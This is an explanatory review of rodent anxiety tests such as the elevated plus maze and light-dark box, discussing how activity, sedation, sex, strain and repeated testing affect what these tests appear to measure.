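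Something like this may happen with real drugs. In *Evidence that the anxiolytic-like effects of chlordiazepoxide on the elevated plus maze* (1995), both chlordiazepoxide, which relieves anxiety in people, and amphetamine, which can provoke it, increased the percentage of time the animals spent on the open arms. Chlordiazepoxide also made the animals walk faster and further. At a low dose, it increased the distance they covered in the closed arms without measurably affecting the anxiety scores.

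The amphetamine result complicates the argument from drugs, because amphetamine had made Pellow's rats avoid the open arms more and had made no difference to Lister's mice. Since avoidance rose in one study, fell in another and didn't change in the third, amphetamine can't settle the question.

### Which measures vary together

Researchers can use factor analysis to check whether avoidance and activity are separable. If they are, open-arm scores should vary together across animals, and closed-arm entries should vary independently of them. Each measure has a loading on each factor, which in the simplest case is the correlation between that measure and that factor.

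Cruz, Frei and Graeff (1994) found roughly this pattern in *Ethopharmacological analysis of rat behavior on the elevated plus-maze*. Time on the open arms and both percentage scores loaded highly on a factor that they linked to anxiety, while closed-arm entries and rearing loaded on another that they linked to motor activity. Armario and Nadal describe an earlier analysis with the same division, and Rodgers and Johnson (1995), in *Factor-analysis of spatiotemporal and ethological measures in the murine elevated plus-maze test*, found it again in 90 undrugged mice.

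Some of this agreement follows from how the measures are calculated. Open time and closed time share the same five minutes, so one tends to fall when the other rises, however anxious the animal is. Total entries are the sum of open and closed entries, so they would be expected to load on both factors, as Cruz and colleagues found. But closed-arm entries were independent of the percentage of open time, which the calculation does not require, so that finding is evidence for two separate tendencies.

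Cruz and colleagues also gave their rats two benzodiazepines and two drugs that provoke anxiety. The two kinds of drug shifted scores on the anxiety factor in opposite directions, and the remaining measures showed no such pattern. This supports their calling it an anxiety factor, but the evidence is limited because all four drugs act on the GABA system.

The separation is less clean for the raw number of open-arm entries, which loaded on both factors in these rats. Entries and time are sometimes nearly interchangeable. In *Effects of environmental and physiological covariates on sex differences*, López-Aumatell, Martínez-Membrives and colleagues (2011) tested 1,456 rats in an elevated zero maze and found a correlation of 0.85 between entries into the open sections and time spent there. But in *Novel Exploration Growth Quantifies Anxiety-like Behaviour in the Elevated Plus Maze*, Zelko, Robinson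 and colleagues say that arm entries and arm time do not correlate in the plus maze, and that researchers therefore draw inconsistent conclusions from them. An animal can make many short visits or a few long ones, and many short visits require more walking.

The number of factors also depends on what the researcher records. Rodgers and Johnson found two factors in the standard scores. Adding time on the central square produced a third, which they thought had to do with decision making. Adding postures and other detailed behaviour raised the total to six, including separate factors for risk assessment, rearing and head-dipping. *Evaluation of the elevated plus-maze and open-field tests* (2002) reports five factors for the plus maze and four for the open field in two strains of mice. Dividing maze behaviour into "anxiety" and "activity" is therefore a reasonable but coarse first step.

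### When fear stops an animal moving

In some studies, activity and avoidance load on the same factor. Armario and Nadal think this is unsurprising. A moderately fearful rat avoids the most dangerous parts of a new place but moves normally in the rest. A very fearful rat is less active overall and even enters the closed arms less. In a group with many very fearful animals, low movement and high avoidance will therefore correlate, and factor analysis will load them on one factor.

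Rodgers and colleagues found that mice that had just lost a fight avoided the open arms and did less of everything else. They point out that very frightened animals typically stop moving, so the avoidance is not necessarily a side effect of inactivity. They also warn that when a drug that may provoke anxiety reduces movement, the reduction doesn't prove that the drug's effect is non-specific.

Correcting for movement can remove some of the effect of anxiety that the test is meant to detect. If fear makes an animal both stay off the open arms and walk less, a researcher who statistically adjusts open-arm time for distance walked will underestimate the effect of fear. Discarding animals that make too few entries avoids percentages based on only two or three entries, but it may also exclude the most frightened animals.

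Researchers cannot use any formula based on arm entries to distinguish a terrified mouse from a sedated one if both sit in a closed arm for five minutes. They need other evidence, such as stress hormones, muscle tone, or a test of movement in a familiar place.

### Diazepam in 234 mice

Pádua-Reis, Nôga and colleagues (2021), in *Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice*, show how much the reading of a drug experiment can depend on movement. They used 116 female and 118 male mice of a single inbred strain, C57BL/6J, in three cohorts:

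- 99 mice got an inactive injection or diazepam at 0.5, 1 or 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, half an hour before the plus maze. At least two days later they went into an open field, again after an injection.
- 87 mice got the same range of doses before the plus maze, but first spent an hour confined in a narrow tube. The researchers hoped that this stress would give diazepam more anxiety to reduce.
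- 48 mice got an inactive injection or the SSRI paroxetine an hour before the maze, and went through the open field on a later day.

Each session lasted ten minutes, and the researchers also analysed the first five minutes separately because five minutes is the standard length. They excluded animals if they jumped off the maze, their injection leaked or their tracking failed, which left about 20 to 25 mice in each maze group.

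In the unstressed mice, no dose of diazepam increased entries into the open arms or the percentage of time spent there. At the highest dose, the mice spent less time on the open arms over the full ten minutes, which would normally suggest anxiety. The same dose made them move less, so sedation is a more likely explanation.

A stale drug or failed injections are unlikely to explain this null result, because all three doses changed the mice's behaviour. As the dose rose, the mice spent less time stretching forward without taking a step, a cautious posture that many researchers read as risk assessment. The maze could also detect a drug effect, because mice given paroxetine entered the open arms much more often than their controls and spent a larger share of their time there.

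The stressed mice are weaker evidence. Their average open-arm scores appeared to rise with the dose, but a few extreme animals accounted for most of the rise, and the differences were far from statistically significant. Diazepam therefore had no demonstrable effect in these mice, but it may still have had a modest one, which an experiment with about 20 mice at each dose can easily miss.

In the open field, all doses of diazepam reduced the time the mice spent moving and the number of times they entered the centre. The two higher doses also reduced the time they spent in the centre. If a researcher had used only the open field and ignored movement, diazepam would have seemed to cause anxiety.

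Paroxetine poses the reverse problem, because it made the mice walk further in the open field, and its effect on movement in the first five minutes on the maze only just missed significance. Some of the extra open-arm exploration may therefore come from greater activity. The mice also responded to a single dose, which patients usually don't. Pádua-Reis and colleagues accept the result because other rodent studies have found the same. That agreement makes paroxetine a dependable control for the maze, but it is weak evidence that the mice were less anxious.

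The title slightly overstates the data. Diazepam could reduce a mouse's anxiety but also sedate it enough to keep it from exploring the open arms. The lowest dose is the best test of this because it did not clearly impair movement in the maze, and it did not increase open-arm exploration either. But the same dose did reduce movement in the open field, so even these mice may have been mildly sedated.

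Other laboratories have found that diazepam does bring C57BL/6 mice onto the open arms. Pádua-Reis and colleagues suggest that the difference might be due to the age of the mice, the floor and length of the arms, the lighting, or the small groups in some of those experiments. They advise laboratories that cannot reproduce the standard diazepam result to consider that the control may be unreliable and to publish the failure, which seems right. They do not argue that diazepam fails to relieve anxiety in people.

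### Is stretching a better measure?

Diazepam changed how much the mice stretched but not where they went, so it may have reduced their anxiety without changing open-arm time. That would fit the low-dose results of Rodgers and colleagues, in which risk assessment changed first.

The case for measuring stretching rests partly on how rats respond to a real predator. Researchers built burrows with transparent sides next to an open surface, showed the rats a cat there and took it away. The rats scanned the surface from the tunnel openings, stretched towards it and eventually crept out with flattened backs. These behaviours seem to help the rats find out whether the danger is still present, and responding to an uncertain danger is close to the usual definition of anxiety. A mouse can also stretch without going anywhere, so the number of stretches should depend less on walking than the number of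 arm entries does.

Pádua-Reis and colleagues conclude the opposite, that stretching is a form of exploration, for three reasons. The dose of diazepam that reduced stretching most was also the most sedative. Mice that had been confined in the tube were presumably more anxious than unstressed mice, but they stretched less. Paroxetine increased stretching, although it made the mice bolder by the usual scores.

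The comparison with stressed mice is the weakest of the three. The stressed and unstressed mice came from separate cohorts, and only the unstressed mice received five days of handling. Rodgers and colleagues also found that mice that had lost a fight stretched more. The paroxetine result is stronger, but a mouse that spends more time near exposed places also has more chances to stretch towards them.

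A much larger sample also casts doubt on the idea that stretching simply measures anxiety. López-Aumatell and colleagues tested 1,456 rats and found that those that stretched more also entered the open sections more and stayed there longer, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.47. If stretching only reflected anxiety, these correlations should be negative. Cruz and colleagues did find a negative relationship in the plus maze, but they looked specifically at risk assessment from inside a closed arm.

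Where the animal stretches may explain much of this disagreement. Rodgers and colleagues separate "protected" stretching, done in a closed arm or on the central square, from stretching on the open arms. In their mice, the protected share of stretching loaded on the anxiety factor along with open-arm avoidance, while total stretching loaded on a factor of its own. A count that ignores location combines stretches made from shelter with those made by a mouse already exploring an open arm.

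Stretching also may not rise steadily with anxiety, because it expresses a conflict between going and staying. A very calm mouse just walks out, and a terrified one may not even look, so the most stretching would come from animals in between. A drug that reduced anxiety could therefore increase or decrease stretching, depending on how frightened the mice were to begin with. Sedation would decrease it in either case.

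Changes in information processing might also affect risk assessment. Scopolamine, which blocks one of the brain's acetylcholine receptors and impairs memory, greatly increased risk assessment in Rodgers and colleagues' maze, and they suspected an effect on cognition. Stretching is a useful addition to the standard scores, especially when researchers record where it happens, but it would be a poor replacement for them. A mouse may stretch less because it is less afraid, less curious or sleepier.

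### Why female rats look less anxious

Women are more likely than men to develop an anxiety disorder, but female rats usually look less anxious than males in the plus maze and the open field. In *Commonly-used rodent tests of anxiety-like behavior lack predictive validity*, Börchers, Krieger and colleagues (2022) found that females spent twice as long as males on the open arms and in the centre of the open field. Females also differed greatly from males in how much they moved, so the researchers added a test that needs no walking and measures how strongly a rat flinches at a sudden loud noise. Females startled almost twice as strongly as males, so by this test they were more anxious.

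Differences in activity may explain the contradiction. *Sex differences in the elevated plus-maze test and large open field test* (2021) reported that, among 47 rats of each sex, females had higher open-arm and centre scores and also travelled further in both tests. In *Factor analysis shows that female rat behaviour is characterized primarily by activity*, Fernandes and colleagues (1999) analysed plus-maze scores separately for each sex. Anxiety accounted for 75% of the variation in males and activity for 24%, whereas in females activity accounted for 57% and anxiety for 34%. The same open-arm score may therefore reflect anxiety more in a male than in a female. López-Aumatell and colleagues also found that activity measures dominated the main factor in females.

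However, more movement doesn't fully explain why some animals spend longer on the open arms. In *Social and anxiety-like behaviors contribute to nicotine self-administration in adolescent outbred rats*, a study of 747 animals, females walked only 5% further than males in the plus maze but spent 26% longer on the open arms, without entering them significantly more often. Dividing the average times by the average numbers of entries gives about 6.6 seconds a visit for females and 5.5 for males. A rat that was only more active would probably make more visits rather than longer ones.

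Avoidance can also vary independently of activity. Female prairie voles in *Limosilactobacillus reuteri administration alters the gut-brain-behavior axis in a sex-dependent manner* spent more time than males on the open arms and in the centre of the open field, although the sexes did not differ in overall movement. *The WAG/Rij Rat Model of Depression Comorbid with Absence Epilepsy* reports that females were more active than males in the open field in two rat strains, but spent a larger share of their time in the centre than males in one strain and a smaller share in the other. In *Sex differences in behavioral measures of anxiety*, ordinary female rats moved more than males on their first test in the plus maze but spent less time on the open arms.

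López-Aumatell and colleagues checked the role of activity more directly by also measuring how far their rats walked in an unfamiliar cage. This distance had correlations of at most about 0.1 with the zero-maze scores, so the measures shared at most about 1% of their variation. The pattern was almost the same within each sex. A general tendency to walk more is therefore unlikely to explain most of the sex difference, although the rats took the two tests about two weeks apart, and movement within the maze may matter more.

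The stage of the female's reproductive cycle may contribute too. In *Chromatin organization in the female mouse brain fluctuates across the oestrous cycle*, female mice in dioestrus, a phase with low oestrogen, looked more anxious than males in all three tests. Females in proestrus, shortly before ovulation, looked less anxious than those in dioestrus. *Sex differences in G protein-coupled estrogen receptor-mediated mechanisms in preclinical models* describes similar changes in rats and reports that giving the hormone estradiol increased open-arm time. But Börchers and colleagues concluded that sex hormones did not drive the differences they saw. Both findings could be right if females' scores vary over the cycle around an average that depends on something else.

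Börchers and colleagues suggest that the startle test may be a better model of anxiety in females. The test avoids the problem of movement, but its agreement with the human sex difference is weak evidence by itself. Researchers who prefer a test because it gives the answer they expected repeat the circular reasoning that critics found in the use of diazepam. Rates of anxiety disorder in men and women also depend partly on social conditions that caged rats don't experience. The mismatch between rats and humans is a strong reason not to use open-arm time to study why women have more anxiety disorders. It is a weaker reason not to use the score to compare treated and untreated females, provided that researchers also measure movement and don't assume that a test validated on males works the same way in females.

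## How the choice of strain changes the answer

Most experiments with these tests use a single strain, and a result in one strain may not hold in another. Breeders produce an inbred strain by mating brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, which makes its members almost genetically identical. Researchers can therefore test ten mice of a strain in the plus maze and ten others in the light-dark box, and compare nearly identical animals that are all new to their test. Averaging each group's scores also removes much of the chance variation in a five-minute session. Ramos and Mormède (1998), in *Stress and emotionality*, recommend comparing strains on several tests to separate the different dimensions of emotional behaviour.

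Inbreeding fixes many traits by chance, because an inbred strain keeps only one variant of each gene. Two strains that differ in anxiety will also differ in many other ways, some of which affect test results. Armario and Nadal expect these differences to distort results more in inbred strains than in outbred ones, which breeders keep genetically varied.

### Activity, learning and eyesight

Eltokhi, Kurpiers and Pitzer (2020), in *Behavioral tests assessing neuropsychiatric phenotypes in adolescent mice*, compared adolescent males and females of three inbred strains, C57BL/6N, DBA/2 and FVB/N. In both the light-dark box and the plus maze, FVB/N mice looked the least anxious and DBA/2 mice the most. In the open field, the strains did not differ in time spent in the centre or distance moved, so that test alone would have given no sign that one strain was more anxious than another.

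The difference between FVB/N and DBA/2 mice is the most certain part of the result. The middle position of C57BL/6N is less certain, because FVB/N mice did not spend significantly longer in the light than C57BL/6N mice.

The same mice also differed in activity. When the researchers monitored them at 46 days old for 24 hours in a cage like their home cage, FVB/N mice moved the most and DBA/2 mice the least. The strains' order from most to least active matched their order from boldest to most timid. Activity probably doesn't fully explain the differences in boldness, because all three strains covered similar distances in the open field.

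FVB/N mice also did badly on tests of learning. They froze less than the other strains in a place where they had received shocks, and they kept entering a zone that gave them shocks. Less freezing could mean that the mice were less afraid, or that they had not connected the place with the shocks.

Eyesight is another possible explanation. FVB/N mice carry a mutation that destroys most of the light-detecting cells in the retina within weeks of birth, and a mouse that can barely see has less reason to avoid a bright compartment. But poor sight does not guarantee a bold score. SJL and C3H mice usually carry the same mutation, and in a larger comparison SJL mice were among the boldest in the light-dark box while C3H mice were average.

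### Nine strains in two tests

Griebel, Belzung and colleagues (2000) made that larger comparison in *Differences in anxiety-related behaviours and in sensitivity to diazepam*. They tested nine strains, two of them outbred (Swiss and NMRI), in the light-dark box and the plus maze, with and without diazepam.

| Strain | Apparent anxiety in the light-dark box | Apparent anxiety in the plus maze | Where diazepam reduced it |
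|---|---|---|---|
| BALB/c | high | intermediate | both tests |
| Swiss | intermediate | intermediate | both tests |
| C3H | intermediate | fairly low | both tests, less clearly |
| CBA | intermediate | low | both tests, less clearly |
| NMRI | intermediate | low | plus maze only |
| C57BL/6 | intermediate | high | plus maze only |
| DBA/2 | intermediate | high | plus maze only |
| NZB | low | high | plus maze only |
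| SJL | low | low | largely unresponsive in both |

Only Swiss and SJL mice have the same level of apparent anxiety in both tests. If low is scored as 1, intermediate as 2 and high as 3, the correlation between the tests across the nine strains is about −0.02, so a strain's level in one test does not predict its level in the other. The calculation is crude, because six of the nine strains share a level in the light-dark box even though their real scores must differ. Griebel and colleagues found both similarities and differences between the two rankings, and concluded that each test represents a different set of behaviours.

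The table also shows how much the results can depend on which strains a researcher picks. BALB/c mice look more anxious than C57BL/6 mice in the box and less anxious in the maze. NZB and SJL mice look alike in the box but are at opposite ends of the range in the maze.

Carola and colleagues also used BALB/c and C57BL/6 in *Evaluation of the elevated plus-maze and open-field tests*, choosing them because they behave very differently. They analysed 28 measures, 15 from the maze and 13 from the open field, and extracted nine factors. Four of these showed significant correlations, and factor scores depended on both the strain and the test. This suggests that the two tests overlap only in part.

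Even that partial overlap may result partly from the choice of two very different strains. Suppose BALB/c mice are both more cautious and less active than C57BL/6 mice, but caution and activity are unrelated within each strain. If a researcher pools all the mice, the two traits will still correlate because the strains differ in both. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether the correlation remains within each strain.

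### The same drug in different strains

Griebel and colleagues found that diazepam reduced C57BL/6 mice's avoidance in the plus maze but not in the light-dark box. A laboratory that tried to validate the box with this very common strain might have concluded that the box was useless, but with BALB/c mice it would have found that the box worked. Pádua-Reis and colleagues found that diazepam did not reduce avoidance in C57BL/6J mice even in the maze, so a strain's response in one laboratory doesn't guarantee the same response in another.

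One simple explanation is that a drug can only reduce anxiety that is already there. Several rows of the table fit this. Diazepam did not reduce anxiety in NZB mice in the box, where they were already bold, but it did in the maze, where they were timid. SJL mice were bold in both tests and responded in neither. But NMRI mice responded only in the maze, even though they avoided its open arms very little. Armario and Nadal likewise find that the explanation often fails for comparisons between strains, although it usually works when researchers have made the animals anxious by stressing them.

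Strains can also absorb or break down a drug at different rates, so the same dose may leave less of it in one strain's brain than in another's. Armario and Nadal recommend measuring at least two unrelated responses to the drug. If a strain is insensitive on both, too little of the drug is probably reaching its target. Low drug levels might explain why the SJL mice barely responded in either test. They are a poor explanation for the C57BL/6 results, since enough diazepam evidently reached those mice's brains to change their behaviour in the maze.

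The effect of deleting a gene also depends on strain. Armario and Nadal describe experiments in which mice without the serotonin transporter were more anxious than normal if they had a C57BL/6J background, but not if they had a 129P1 background. The contradiction between the effects of this deletion and those of SSRIs, which block the same transporter, may therefore be partly specific to certain strains. Deleting the gene for proenkephalin, from which the body makes some of its own opioids, increased anxiety in the light-dark box and the startle test in mice with a C57BL/6J background, but in the zero maze and a test of social interaction in mice with a DBA/2J background.

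### Four strains of rats, day by day

In *Emotional reactivity and cognitive performance in aversively motivated tasks* (2009), van der Staay, Schuurman and colleagues tested eight male rats from each of four inbred strains, Brown Norway, Lewis, Fischer 344 and Wistar Kyoto. The rats spent five minutes a day in an open field for five days, in a plus maze for two days, and in a ring-shaped light-dark box for three days.

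On their first day in the maze, Fischer rats had the highest share of open-arm time, while Brown Norway, Lewis and Wistar Kyoto rats all scored about the same. On the second day, the strains did not differ significantly. The result only just missed significance (the test statistic was 2.92, and about 2.95 would have been enough), so it does not show that the strains had become alike. But Fischer rats had clearly lost much of their boldness overnight, and the strains changed by very different amounts. A laboratory that gave its rats a practice session before the test would have had little reason to call Fischer rats the boldest.

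The light-dark box gave steadier results. On all three days, Wistar Kyoto and Lewis rats spent more time in the dark than Fischer and Brown Norway rats did. Brown Norway rats therefore looked bold in the box, although on the first day in the maze they had been no bolder than Wistar Kyoto or Lewis rats.

Fischer rats moved the least in the open field, which by Hall's old interpretation made them the most fearful strain, but they had also used the open arms most. Van der Staay and colleagues looked for a common trait behind the three tests, both with the strain differences left in and with them statistically removed, and found no convincing evidence of one. With only 32 rats, they could easily have missed a weak common trait, but they should have detected a strong one.

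Another laboratory had already compared two of these strains, Fischer and Wistar Kyoto, and found something different. Nosek, Dennis and colleagues (2008), in *Context and strain-dependent behavioral response to stress*, used 8 to 10 male rats in each group. Unstressed rats of the two strains spent similar amounts of time on the open arms, and Fischer rats were more active in the open field. The rats came from a different supplier, were about two months younger, and lived alone before the tests rather than in pairs. The light was also brighter, at 60 lux instead of 5. Any of these differences might have mattered, but we can't tell from these two studies which did.

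Nosek and colleagues also confined some rats in a tube for an hour before testing. Afterwards, Fischer rats spent more time on the open arms, as if the stress had calmed them, while Wistar Kyoto rats showed no such change. In the open field, the same confinement made Wistar Kyoto rats spend longer in the centre, because they froze there after the experimenters placed them in it at the start. Spending longer in the centre would normally count as boldness.

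### Why two strains can't validate a test

Anxiety tests are often checked by whether they separate a strain reputed to be anxious from one reputed to be calm in the expected direction, but this is weak evidence. Armario and Nadal describe a 1993 experiment by Trullas and Skolnick that shows why. It measured open-arm time and the strength of the startle response in seven strains of mice. Across the seven strain averages, strains that startled more tended to spend less time on the open arms, as one would expect if both measures reflected anxiety. But in any given pair of strains, the one that startled more was not reliably the one that avoided the open arms more.

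Armario and Nadal think tests probably rank strains differently because of genes unrelated to anxiety. One strain may startle weakly because it hears badly, and another may stay off the open arms because it is sluggish. These effects tend to cancel out across many strains, but when only two are compared, a single effect can reverse their ranking.

A short calculation gives an idea of how often this should happen. If strain averages on two tests follow bell curves and have a correlation of size *r* in the expected direction, the chance that two randomly chosen strains fall in the expected order is

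1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

If two tests have a correlation of 0.7 across strains, which is high for behavioural tests, any two strains have a 75% chance of falling in the same order on both. Seven strains make 21 possible pairs, so about five pairs would be in opposite orders. If the tests are uncorrelated, the chance of the same order is 50%. Finding one pair in the same order therefore favours a correlation of 0.7 over no correlation by only 75 to 50. Testing more mice from the same two strains will not help much, because it only measures the same two averages more precisely.

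The sample size for this kind of validation is the number of strains. To be statistically significant, a correlation has to reach 0.95 with four strains, about 0.75 with seven, and about 0.51 with fifteen. The seven-strain result is encouraging because startle does not require walking, so a shared dependence on activity probably does not explain it. But seven strains are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

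Selectively bred rats show the problem even more clearly. Researchers bred one line for low open-arm time and another for high open-arm time. According to Armario and Nadal, the lines also differed in the expected direction in a light-dark box, which suggests that they differ in more than their liking for open arms. In the startle test, however, the supposedly anxious line startled less than the calm one. With only these two lines, researchers could argue for or against open-arm time as a measure of anxiety, depending on which of the two tests they used. Armario and Nadal suggest breeding two or three separate pairs of lines from the same stock, since the same chance difference is unlikely to appear in every pair.

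Even a consistently calm strain can carry genes that increase anxiety. In *Low-Anxiety Rat Phenotypes Can Be Further Reduced through Genetic Intervention*, De Medeiros, Pereira and colleagues (2013) used ten generations of crossing to move one region of chromosome 4 from Lewis rats into the bolder Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat, keeping the rest of the genome nearly the same. Although the region came from the more anxious strain, it made the bold rats bolder. They moved about more in the inner part of the open field and looked less anxious in the light-dark box and other tests. They were also more active in unfamiliar places generally, so some of the change may reflect activity rather than anxiety. Either way, a strain's average combines many genetic effects, some of which oppose one another.

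Recombinant inbred strains help to separate such effects. Breeders cross two inbred strains, then inbreed many separate families of descendants, so that each family ends up with its own fixed mixture of the original genes. If two scores are correlated only because the original strains differed in both, the correlation should mostly disappear across the new strains, unless the genes responsible lie close together. *Genetic analysis of anxiety related behaviors* used 28 such strains from a cross between C57BL/6J and A/J mice. It measured transitions in the light-dark box, the response to diazepam and activity in the open field, and the pattern across strains suggested that several chromosome regions were involved.

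### Why strain explains so little in the pooled drug studies

Rosso and colleagues pooled the effects of anxiety drugs in mice and found that strain explained much less of the disagreement between published studies than the evidence above would suggest. They attributed only 16% of the variation between studies to strain for open-arm time, and 3% for time in the light.

Part of the answer is that their percentages describe drug effects, not the strains' baseline anxiety. Each effect size compares treated mice with untreated ones, normally of the same strain. If C57BL/6 mice avoid the open arms more than SJL mice do, that tendency is present in both treated and untreated mice and largely cancels out.

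Griebel and colleagues found that the strains also differed in their response to diazepam. A large difference between strains can still explain little of the variation in results between studies, because its share depends on how much everything else varies. Suppose a drug has a true effect size of 0.8 in one strain and 0.2 in another, and half of all studies use each. The strain difference then contributes a variance of 0.09. If doses, lighting, handling and other differences between laboratories contribute another 0.49, strain accounts for 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16% of the total, even though the drug's effect is four times as large in one strain as in the other.

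The share falls further if most laboratories use the same strain. If nine in ten studies in this example used the responsive strain, strain would account for only about 6%, although the two strains would differ as much as before. Griebel and colleagues offered their results as a guide to choosing the best strain for drug experiments. As more laboratories follow such advice, strain will vary less in the literature and the tests will look better, because researchers will have left out the animals in which the tests fail.

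Strain differences could also cancel out if they change from one laboratory to the next, as they did for Fischer and Wistar Kyoto rats. A strain that responded strongly to a drug in one laboratory and weakly in another would look ordinary on average. Wahlsten, Bachmanov and colleagues (2006) report in *Stability of inbred mouse strain differences in behavior and brain size* that such results had led some researchers to suspect that behaviour was too unstable for detailed genetic analysis.

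Strain differences in untreated mice can carry over from one laboratory to another within a joint project. In *Anxiety-related behavior in 8 inbred strains of mice surveyed in three laboratories* (Golani, Elmer and colleagues, 2003), the strains' scores on some measures correlated above 0.9 between every pair of laboratories, while on others the correlations fell to about 0.6. This doesn't establish that strain differences carry over across hundreds of independent drug studies.

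A single strain name can also cover several substrains, which are colonies that have accumulated their own mutations because breeders have kept them apart for decades. *Substrain-specific behavioral variation in female C57BL/6 and C57BL/10 mice* (2026) reports that one C57BL/6 substrain froze more in an unfamiliar chamber than several others, before any of the mice had received a shock. In *A comparative phenotypic and genomic analysis of C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N mouse strains*, C57BL/6N mice startled less than C57BL/6J mice at several research centres, except among females at one centre. Counting all of these animals as "C57BL/6" turns differences between substrains into unexplained variation.

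The 3% for time in the light remains surprising. Rosso and colleagues found that strain mattered less in the box than in the maze, but the table above suggests the opposite, because diazepam clearly worked in the box in some strains and not in others. The box studies may have used fewer strains, or the pattern in the table may be partly chance, since it comes from one set of experiments. Testing the same drug at the same doses in several strains and laboratories would help decide between these explanations.

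## What changes when an animal is tested a second time

Fischer rats explored the open arms of the plus maze much less on their second day in it than on their first. Many other rats and mice also explore the open arms less once they know the maze. Benzodiazepines often no longer reduce this avoidance on the second visit. Researchers call both changes one-trial tolerance, although the drugs can stop working in animals whose undrugged behaviour has not changed.

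After a single five-minute visit to the maze, a benzodiazepine no longer reduces a rat's avoidance, even if the rat had no drug on the day of that visit. "Tolerance" is an odd word for this, because tolerance to that effect normally takes about three weeks of daily injections to develop.

### File's experiments with chlordiazepoxide

In *One-trial tolerance to the anxiolytic effects of chlordiazepoxide in the plus-maze*, File (1990) gave rats 7.5 mg/kg of chlordiazepoxide before each of two tests. On the first test, the drug reduced avoidance as usual. On the second, the drugged rats no longer differed from the controls, whose scores had stayed the same. The drug also had no effect on rats that received it only before their second test, so experience of the maze was enough to remove the effect. Lister had already seen a weaker version of this in the 1987 mouse study.

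File, Mabbutt and Hitchcott (1990), in *Characterisation of the phenomenon of "one-trial tolerance"*, followed this up with five experiments, mostly on groups of eight or nine male rats:

- **Interval.** All the rats got chlordiazepoxide before the test. Those that had visited the maze one or two weeks earlier avoided the open arms more than those that had only had an earlier injection.
- **A huge first dose.** Thirteen rats made their first visit on 75 mg/kg, ten times the usual dose. On the normal dose the next day, they still responded strongly, spending 32% to 42% of their time on the open arms, while undrugged controls spent 8%.
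- **A different maze.** Rats went into a metal maze first and a wooden one the next day. The drug still lost much of its effect.
- **Confinement.** Some rats spent their first session shut in a closed arm, and others spent it trapped on an open arm. The next day the drug worked in the first group but not in the second.
- **Three days in a row.** The drug's effect disappeared overnight, while the controls hardly changed.

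These are the average shares of time on the open arms in the three-day experiment:

| Treatment | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water every day | 16.2% | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| Chlordiazepoxide every day | 40.5% | 17.0% | 25.2% |
| Chlordiazepoxide on days 1 and 2, water on day 3 | 38.6% | 14.0% | 17.4% |

The share of entries made into open arms is less clear. On day 2 it was 28.9% in the rats given the drug every day and 15.6% in the controls, so some of the drug's effect may have persisted.

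The two-week interval suggests that the rats learned something on their first visit, and the results with the huge dose support this. Benzodiazepines impair memory, so the heavily drugged rats may have remembered nothing of the maze. Many of them were also very inactive during the first session, but the more active ones responded to the drug just as well the next day, so inactivity does not explain the response.

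### When untreated animals change too

File's control rats behaved the same on every visit, but other laboratories have found that untreated animals avoid the open arms more on their second visit. Rodgers and Shepherd (1993) used 60 male DBA/2 mice in *Influence of prior maze experience on behaviour and response to diazepam*. Half of the mice spent five minutes in the plus maze on day 1. All the mice then had daily injections of diazepam or an inactive solution for eight days before the test on day 9.

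Mice new to the maze spent about 13% of the test on the open arms without diazepam, and 36% and 38% at the two doses. Experienced mice spent about 7% there without the drug, and 11% and 9% with it. Diazepam was still active in the experienced mice, since it roughly halved how often they reared up.

The undrugged mice with maze experience had spent 15.8% of their first visit on the open arms, and less than half that share of their second. The difference between them and the undrugged newcomers approached significance but did not reach it. If anything, the experienced mice's lower baseline should have made the drug's effect easier to see, because their scores had more room to rise.

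Rodgers and Shepherd repeated the design with another 60 mice but used the light-dark box as the final test. A visit to the plus maze eight days earlier made undrugged mice spend more time in the light. The increase was about as large as the one diazepam caused in mice without maze experience, and diazepam did not add to it. The experienced mice may already have been as bold as mice get in that box, so the drug could not make them bolder.

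So one visit to the plus maze made mice look more anxious in the maze and less anxious in the box. A general rise or fall in anxiety cannot explain both results. The effect of experience can also be opposite in different strains. Rodgers and Shepherd cite an experiment in which five minutes in an unfamiliar arena just before the plus maze made DBA/2 mice use the open arms less and mice of another strain use them more.

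Even tests that look nothing like the plus maze can change how an animal later behaves in it. *Effects of test experience, closed-arm wall color, and illumination level on behavior* reports that C57BL/6J mice with experience of certain other behavioural tests explored the open arms less than inexperienced mice. They also had a smaller corticosterone response to the maze, which suggests less stress rather than more. But the hormone response may be smaller because mice that stay in the closed arms are exposed to less stress.

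### What might the animal have learned?

File and Hitchcott first proposed that a visit to the maze causes the same adaptation in the brain as weeks of daily benzodiazepines. This would explain why the control rats didn't change, because the adaptation would show only when the animal got the drug. The proposal does not easily explain the changes in untreated mice, and researchers have instead mostly argued about what the animal learns.

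One possibility is that the animal acquires a phobia on its first visit, a specific and lasting fear of the open arms that benzodiazepines do not treat. File, Zangrossi and colleagues (1993) raised this possibility in the title of *Trial 2 in the elevated plus-maze: a different form of fear?* Rodgers and Shepherd point out that benzodiazepines are also ineffective against phobias in people.

Rodgers and Shepherd also offer an explanation that doesn't involve a new fear. An animal on its first visit is curious and may be looking for a way out, so it has reason to try the open arms. By the second visit it knows that they lead nowhere, so it has little reason to leave the closed arms. It then has no conflict between exploring and staying safe, and a drug that reduces anxiety does not make it enter the open arms more.

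The animal might also remember where the sheltered arms are and go straight back to them. It would then spend less of the session finding its way around, whether or not it had become more afraid.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| What the animal learned | What should cause the tolerance | What should restore the drug's effect |
|---|---|---|
| To fear the open arms | time on an open arm | a first visit with no open arms |
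| That the open arms lead nowhere | a chance to find out that there is no exit | a new reason to explore |
| Where shelter is | time in a closed arm | moving or disguising the shelter |

File's confinement experiment is evidence against the idea that the drug stops working on a second test because rats remember where shelter is. Rats confined to a closed arm had the best chance to learn that it was safe, yet the drug still worked in them. It failed in rats confined to an open arm, which learned little about shelter. Both results fit a phobia, but they also fit rats losing a reason to explore, because a rat that spends five minutes on an open arm learns that it cannot escape that way.

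Other evidence is consistent with the phobia but can also be explained without it. Rodgers and Shepherd cite an experiment in which mice that had been forced onto the open arms left them sooner when tested again. In another, rats spent half of the first minute on the open arms but only 5% of the fifth, so avoidance can build up within a single session. Curiosity would also fade over those five minutes, and a mouse that has already looked for an exit has no reason to look again.

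The phobia explanation does not easily account for File's controls. If the rats had learned to fear the open arms, they should have avoided them more on the second visit, and their scores had room to fall from 16%. Their new fear may have cancelled out a general calming as the maze became familiar, but the two changes would have had to be almost exactly the same size.

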